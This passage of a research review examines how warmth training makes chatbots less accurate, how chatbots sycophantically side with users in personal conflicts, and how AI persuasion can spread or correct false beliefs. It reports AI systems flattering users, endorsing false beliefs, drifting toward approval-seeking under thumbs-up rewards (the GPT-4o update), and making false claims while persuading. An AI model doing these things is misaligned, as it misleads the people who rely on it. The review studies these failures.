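| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 500 | 8.6 |

The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. It agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

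Some of the warm models' errors were serious. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) compares two answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," and claimed that declassified American documents supported the theory that he escaped.

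### How many more errors?

Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, and the average relative increase was 60%.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately") and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

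These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which reports that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors. The University of Oxford repeats that range as a key finding. The range fits the larger gaps for particular models and prompts, which the 2025 version by Ibrahim and colleagues lists in full. The table shows some of these gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

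| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and prompt had a gap of 10 points or more, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's gaps were mostly between 2 and 8 points. So 7.4 points describes the effect of warmth training on ordinary questions much better than "10 to 30" does.

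A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) confusingly calls warm chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". In the worst case, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% of its original accuracy.

The finding about sadness also does not hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and the two Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

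Only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs comes from agreeing with the user. Across the same range of personal remarks, the warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher than the original models' when the user stated no belief, so adding a false belief widened the gap by only about 3.4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. That figure seems to include the whole gap, since the original models got about a quarter of these questions wrong, and 11 points is a little over 40% of that.

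### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

On two tests of general ability, nearly all the warm models' scores stayed within three points of the originals. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, but its accuracy barely changed when the main questions came without personal remarks. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of the warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

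Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. But a 100-character difference in length was associated with a difference of only 0.32 points, so the 143-character difference explains less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a gap of 7.0 points.

In the most important control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Llama-70B improved, while Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed about the same. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Because both versions learned from the same conversations, the subject matter can't explain the difference.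 The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o because the researchers trained its cold version at a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less.

However, the cold style isn't neutral. If training on old ChatGPT conversations harmed the models somewhat and learning to be concise helped them, the two effects could cancel out and make the cold models look unaffected. Training the models on the same conversations in their original wording would have tested this.

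A smaller weakness is that the researchers left refusals out of the analysis. The two original Llama models declined to answer about 5% of the medical questions, while their warm versions declined less than 1%. If the original models tended to refuse the hardest questions, excluding refusals made those models look slightly more accurate. This can't explain much of the overall result, because the other three models rarely refused medical questions in either version.

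### Asking for warmth in the prompt

A company can also make a chatbot warmer without training it, by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, and found smaller and less consistent losses than after fine-tuning.

In the 2025 results, the effect of a warm prompt varied by model. Llama-70B's accuracy rose 4.4 points on plain questions and fell only when the user was both sad and mistaken, by 3.7 points. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief.

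Shi and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave a similar prompt to two smaller models. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Llama-8B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason, but its accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o mini got its best trivia score when it was told to be warm on emotional matters and direct on factual ones, and its mathematics score fell by only about a point. So a warm prompt may do less harm if it limits warmth to emotional matters.

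### Why might warmth cause errors?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models may learn from human text that warm language and agreement go together. People who want to seem kind often soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. If a model learns this pattern, training it to sound warmer would also make it agree more. Human feedback could add to this effect if raters prefer warm answers to correct ones.

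This fits the finding that users' false beliefs reduced accuracy more in warm models. It also fits the larger gap for sad users in three of the five models, since people find it harder to contradict someone who is upset. The rewriting instructions may have strengthened the link by telling GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, so a milder kind of friendliness might do less harm.

But the explanation doesn't easily account for every error. The warm models also did worse on trivia questions where the user had expressed no opinion for them to contradict. For example, when asked which war had the most casualties among those the United States did not fight in, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States played a significant role in it. That looks more like a careless mistake than a result of avoiding disagreement. Nobody has yet tested the mechanism directly, for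 example by training a model on warm conversations in which the speaker firmly corrects the other person.

### Is the training data to blame?

Shi and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing from the original study. They fine-tuned three small models, versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

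| Question set | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Models trained without any added warmth lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test. The training conversations were long and varied, while the test questions were short and factual. If so, the warm models in the original study may have lost accuracy because they were trained on the wrong kind of task.

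The objection is serious, but it doesn't overturn the result. If training on the conversations lowered accuracy whatever their tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too, unless their concise style happened to compensate. Shi and colleagues did not train a cold version. They also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the original study found that most warm models did about as well as before on a multiple-choice test. Their models had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), similar to Llama-8B, which lost almost no accuracy on plain questions in the original study. Settling the dispute would require training larger models on warm, cold and original replies, then testing them all on questions that require written answers.

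Shi and colleagues also trained models on data that matched the tests. They collected 4,803 examples of tasks such as mathematics, medicine and emotional support, and wrote warm answers to all of them. After this training, the models' accuracy on the three question sets in the table stayed within three points of the originals. This suggests models can learn a warm style without losing much factual accuracy. However, many of the training examples came from the same collections as the test questions, and a company wouldn't have that advantage with real users.

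However, the warm models' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes at other times. Models that learned to vary their tone by task, using warmth only for emotional support, scored higher in all three cases. Warmth in every answer seems to have reduced honesty, so the claim that warmth is not the root cause is too strong.

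### From wrong answers to false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' mistakes and had people rate how warm the models sounded, but did not test whether anyone believed or relied on the answers. The study therefore shows that the models became less trustworthy, but not whether users' trust in them changed.

Users could accept more false answers from a warm model both because it makes more errors and because its friendly style makes them more trusting. On plain questions, the original models were right about 81% of the time and the warm ones about 75%. Suppose a user accepts half of the wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, she will accept about 9 false ones from an original model and 13 from a warm one, even if the style has no effect on her. If the friendly style also leads her to accept three-quarters of the wrong answers, as in the earlier worked example, she will accept 19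 false ones from the warm model.

The size of the effect in current products is uncertain. All five models date from 2024, and large developers use more elaborate training than the single method in this study. Ibrahim and colleagues argue, plausibly, that many makers of companion apps will keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs. They also acknowledge that users may rarely disclose emotions while asking factual questions, which would make the larger gaps matter less often. But companion apps may train on conversations far more intimate than those in the study, which could make the problem worse.

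### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose friends have humiliated him for believing that the earth is flat. A chatbot can say that the earth is round and still be kind about the humiliation. The practical problem is training a model to do both.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier, adding phrases such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. This supports the idea that small changes in tone can be safe, but the announcement gave no figures and did not mention accuracy.

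In late 2025, Anthropic gave its new models older conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been too agreeable, and measured how often the new models changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributed the difference to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Both models still scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations, so developers can greatly reduce excessive agreement even if some trade-off remains.

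Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training newer models on invented conversations in which users push back against relationship advice. When giving such advice, Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that sycophancy and invented facts had fallen markedly, but discouraging or moralising "wet blanket" replies had become slightly more common.

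Pulipaka and colleagues tested this trade-off in eight models from 2026. An AI program played a user who pressured the model over five messages. Another AI scored each conversation on whether the model gave in or flattered the user and, separately, on whether it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings. The researchers tried an ordinary prompt, a prompt with instructions to put accuracy first, and a prompt with instructions to be both firm and proportionately warm. The table shows the share of conversations that two of the models failed.

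| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: too agreeable | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: mishandled feelings | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: too agreeable | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: mishandled feelings | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |

The balanced prompt gave most of the benefit of the accuracy-first prompt with almost none of its coldness. It also cut excessive agreement by about half or more in the other two models the researchers tried. They tuned the prompt by hand to score well on their own rules, so it may work less well with real users. The test measures only one part of accuracy, whether a model keeps to a justified position under pressure. It doesn't cover the plain factual questions on which Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worse. Even with the balanced prompt, GPT-6 Astra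 was too agreeable in about one conversation in twelve, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in one in four.

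## Chatbots that agree with and flatter the user

People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel tend to trust it slightly more if it takes their side, and they become more certain that they were right. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warm models endorse users' false beliefs about facts. A chatbot can also endorse a user's actions, but looking up facts can't settle a question such as whether she owes her sister an apology.

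Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots endorse users' conduct and how this affects the users.

### How often models take the user's side

The researchers tested 11 language models on requests for general advice, on posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, and on statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They chose only Reddit posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

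| Material | People approved | Models approved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 potentially harmful acts | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of two gaps, 48 percentage points for advice and 51 for Reddit posts. In relative terms, when users asked for advice, the models affirmed their actions more than twice as often as humans did.

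The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the full counts. Of all replies to requests for advice, the average model openly approved in about 25% and openly disapproved in 3%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. Much of the gap therefore comes from how rarely models disapprove.

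The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have scored 50%. When the researchers let them answer freely, they backed the poster in 56% of the replies that took a side. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park without bins. The top human comment was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

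### Strangers, friends and chatbots

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect ordinary social life, where people also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). This is a fair point, since one of the human replies in the test began "It sounds bad because it's bad," which few people would say to a friend.

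In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single comparison between chatbots and people is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often expect neutrality from AI. The results also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers. The researchers don't know whether friends and relatives would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

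Their choice makes sense for someone who wants an outside opinion. She knows her best friend is on her side and can take that into account, but she may not do the same with a chatbot. Still, the 49% figure doesn't measure how much more a chatbot agrees with her than her friends would.

### Three experiments on quarrels

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. In one, a man at his brother's house tells his family that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either backed the poster or, like the Reddit users, found the poster at fault.

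In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions were also told to be polite and empathetic. The table shows how ratings differed between people the chatbot agreed with and people it criticized.

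| | Imagined quarrel, varying tone | Imagined quarrel, varying label | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +6% | Higher | +8% |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +6% | Higher | +9% |
| Intention to return | +13% | Higher | +13% |

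The percentage differences in how much people felt in the right look somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on the scale running from 1 to 7. On a scale from 0 to 6, the 62% would become about 89%. In points, the ratings differed by 2.0 for the first imagined quarrels and by 1.0 for the real ones, where they averaged about 5.2 with the agreeing chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Trust differed by less than half a point in the live chat.

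Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the other person was imaginary.

### The lack of a neutral group

None of the experiments had a neutral condition, so they can't show how much of each difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. Suppose people who discussed their quarrel with nobody would rate themselves 4.7 out of 7 for being in the right. The agreeing chatbot would then have raised the rating by half a point, and the critical one would have lowered it by half a point. If those people would instead rate themselves 5.0, criticism would account for most of the difference.

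Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. They could have avoided that problem by asking some people to write about their conflict without getting any reply.

The experiment also doesn't show that people would trust an agreeing chatbot more than one that weighed their case honestly. The agreeing chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations. But the other chatbot treated everything users did as morally unacceptable, which no commercial chatbot does, and people may have trusted it less because it was unfair.

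In the imagined quarrels, Reddit's verdict gives a rough standard for who was right, and the supportive replies left people further from it. The live chat had no such standard because the researchers deliberately asked about conflicts where either side might have a point, and some participants were probably in the right. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot can change how people see their own quarrels, but not that the agreeing version made their judgement worse.

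### A friendly tone and a human label

One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the tone. Some participants read a plain reply, while others read one with the same content written in the style of a close friend, beginning "Hey there". The friendly tone changed participants' ratings of how much they were in the right by no more than about 0.15 points on average. Neither this change nor the effect on their willingness to make amends was significant. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine is therefore unlikely to protect people from the effects of its agreement.

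In the other experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. The human label raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 1.1 points and trust in its capability by about 0.6. But the replies swayed people no more with the human label than with the AI label, which fits what Cheng and colleagues report about labels on persuasive messages.

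Lower trust therefore did not mean less influence, so telling users that advice comes from an AI may make them trust it less without making them any harder to sway. One possible reason is that the replies gave arguments, and a reader can find an argument convincing without trusting its source, especially an argument that she did nothing wrong.

### Why an agreeing chatbot seems objective

Some participants called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair", perhaps partly because of its wording. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) explains that models rarely told users outright that they were right, but tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. When a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the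 relationship.

People may also expect machines to be impartial. If so, they will take a chatbot's agreement as evidence that they are right, which can mislead them. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right in a quarrel. She assumes that the chatbot would side with her 90% of the time if she were right and 10% if she were wrong. By Bayes' rule, its support raises her confidence to 90%. If it actually sides with users 51% of the time when they are wrong, as in the Reddit test, her confidence should rise only to 64%. In the live chat, where the instructions fixed the chatbot's opinion in advance, its support shouldn't have raised a user's confidence at all.

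Stanford reports that participants described both kinds of chatbot as objective at the same rate, but this is weak evidence for its suggestion that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the comparison came from searching participants' written comments for words like "unbiased", which appeared in 7% of comments about the agreeing chatbot and 8% of those about the critical one. More than nine in ten people didn't raise the subject, and each participant saw only one chatbot, so they had nothing to compare it with.

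The experiment with labels provides better evidence. It asked participants to rate the adviser's objectivity, and agreement had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings. However, some people may have rated the adviser as objective because it had already convinced them.

### How user approval can reward agreement

What a chatbot learns in training depends on which answers score highly, which is also a likely reason that chatbots leave out expressions of doubt. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A simplified version with two signals is

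reward = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × approval

Here *w* is the weight on quality. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.8, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could unintentionally make a chatbot more flattering by giving users' reactions more weight.

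*When the market asks no price* describes a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, which implies that training on human feedback will favour endorsing users' beliefs if answers that do so also tend to earn higher rewards. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. Sycophancy was common before the best-known case of it. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found it in five commercial assistants and thought training was the likely cause.

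### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained more specifically that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

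OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the new model's sycophancy. Its results on the standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. Their approval was poor evidence because the company had just trained the model to win approval, and a model that had learned to flatter people would win it more easily than one that hadn't.

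OpenAI gave no measurements in either account and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings were to blame. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is more credible, since a company has little reason to invent that.

OpenAI sensibly promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help less, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the adviser that agreed with them. However, they stated this intention only a few minutes later, so it is weak evidence of how satisfied they would be after months.

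### When flattery lowers trust

Compliments and agreement can work against each other. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied them separately. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o, which first gave a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. It then either adopted that opinion or kept giving both sides. It also praised some participants, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and used neutral language with others. The table shows how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

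| | Adopted the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot complimented users, agreeing with them made it seem less sincere. One participant compared it to a "yes man" and called it "VERY disingenuous". When the chatbot's tone was neutral, agreeing made it seem more sincere. One person in that group noticed that the chatbot kept agreeing but credited his own arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

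Sun and Wang conclude that flattery combined with agreement lowers trust, but they inferred this indirectly, from ratings of authenticity. The study of Aida used the same method and has the same weakness. Sun and Wang also found influences in the other direction. Compliments made the chatbot feel more like company, which was associated with higher trust, and agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. They don't report average trust for each of the four versions, so the chatbot that both flattered and agreed may not have been the least trusted overall.

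The compliments were hard to notice. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot at 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and praise, and the neutral one at 4.81. This small gap makes it less certain that the compliments caused the difference in authenticity.

Cheng and colleagues' results make the pattern more believable. In their experiment on tone, agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points when the reply was plain but, judging by the 2025 version of the paper, by almost nothing when the reply sounded like a close friend. Two experiments on different subjects therefore suggest that agreement raises trust most when it doesn't sound like flattery. If a company responded to complaints by removing the praise and keeping the agreement, people could end up trusting its chatbot more without having any better reason to.

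Sun and Wang found no overall change in people's opinions of driverless cars. Among those who began with a clear opinion, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, compared with 57% after talking to the neutral, balanced one. With about 56 people in each group, chance could explain the gap. There was also no correct opinion, so the experiment can't show whether anyone became more credulous.

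### Making chatbots less agreeable

Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use, which might put people off. The live chat partly supports this, since people preferred the agreeing chatbot even though both versions had instructions to be empathetic. But the critical version showed an exaggerated form of candour. The balanced prompt described above made GPT-6 Astra much less agreeable without making it cold.

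According to Stanford University, Cheng's team found an even simpler way to make a model more critical: telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". But a more critical model doesn't necessarily have better judgement. A chatbot that found fault with everyone would tell users as little about their quarrels as one that always took their side. A good test would therefore include both people who were in the right and people who were in the wrong, and count how often the chatbot misjudged each group.

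Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still agree too readily under pressure, as the tests of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed.

Misleading hints can also sway chatbots on questions with a correct answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) tested five chatbots on diagnostic questions about the mouth and jaw. Depending on the chatbot and the hint, the rate of sycophancy ranged from 12.5% for Grok to 54.0% for Gemini. Hints that invoked authority nearly tripled the odds of sycophancy compared with other misleading hints. By contrast, *When the market asks no price* cites research in which models echoed a user's opinion regardless of the expertise the user claimed. The difference may depend on the task, since there is more reason to defer to an expert on a jaw X-ray than on a matter of opinion. The radiology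 rates include questions that the chatbots had already got wrong without a hint, so the rates don't show how much the hints reduced accuracy.

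## Chatbots that try to change people's minds

Agreeing with users is an easy way for a chatbot to win their trust, and a chatbot that argues with them gives this up. It can still change their minds, and it seems to do so mainly by making factual claims. Users can rarely tell during the conversation whether those claims are true.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each model had instructions to argue for one side of a political issue, from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers defined the effect as

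persuasion = average agreement after the conversation − average agreement in the control group

People who talked to the chatbot ended an average of 9.4 points higher than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about two-fifths of the effect remained.

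The researchers then tested what made a model more persuasive, and had another model check the accuracy of its claims.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Mixed |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies for persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
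| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (most persuasive models) |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | Not reported |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from post-training, the training a model gets after it learns to predict text. Differences in post-training therefore mattered more than a tenfold increase in scale.

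The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made Llama-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points, despite widespread fears about tailored propaganda. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. A chatbot can respond to what a person writes without such a profile, so the 0.4 points measure only what the profile adds. Yazan and colleagues cite conflicting results from other work, including an experiment in which GPT-4 with personal information persuaded people better than humans did, and a project in which an apparent benefit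 of personalisation disappeared once the researchers added a comparison group without it.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for making chatbots persuasive, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

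The number of claims may not be the cause, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence could also make a model sound more expert or write more, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations were more convincing but no easier to judge. Still, the pattern held for several ways of making models more persuasive, so coincidence is unlikely.

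More claims usually meant less accuracy. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conversations, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models were persuasive. When they told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also didn't test whether participants believed particular false claims, so it's unknown how many left the conversation misinformed.

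One prediction was that AI could out-argue even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with people, including four world debating champions, and found AI more persuasive.

### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

Persuasion can also make people less credulous. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated a one-sentence summary of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute their evidence. A control group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

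Compared with the control group, belief fell by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. In the first experiment, the reduction had not faded two months later. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, which suggests that trust helps a chatbot persuade. But among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated reductions still ranged from about 7 to 14 points, so a chatbot can persuade people who say they don't trust it.

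The main finding looks sound, though the exact figures are less certain than they first appeared. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, the researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which again show that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

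The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking found that 91% of the theories were false. In one experiment the instructions allowed GPT-4o to lie, and in another they required it to make accurate arguments.

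| GPT-4o's instructions | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Argue against the theory, lying allowed | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Argue for the theory, lying allowed | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Argue against the theory, accurate arguments only | −11.0 | 4.0% |
| Argue for the theory, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | 5.9% |

When the model was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Requiring it to be accurate cut its ability to spread them by more than half and only slightly reduced its ability to debunk them. A model can still mislead people by choosing its facts selectively, which may explain some of the 4.6-point misleading effect that remained. Newer models may also refuse to promote conspiracy theories, as GPT-5.2 almost always did.

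False claims seem to have mattered more here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that people on both sides of most political issues have real facts to use, whereas someone arguing that the government controls people with aircraft trails has few.

Participants also could not reliably tell when the chatbot was misleading them. In a version of the experiment with most of GPT-4o's safeguards removed, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. They saw the chatbot as about equally unbiased in both cases. One reason may be that the misleading chatbot was partly agreeing with them, since each participant had chosen a theory that seemed at least possible to them.

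### Does it matter who is speaking?

If arguments persuade people because they trust the speaker, changing who they think is speaking should change how persuasive the arguments are. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model sounded human. Neither change significantly affected how much participants' confidence in their beliefs fell, which was about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs.

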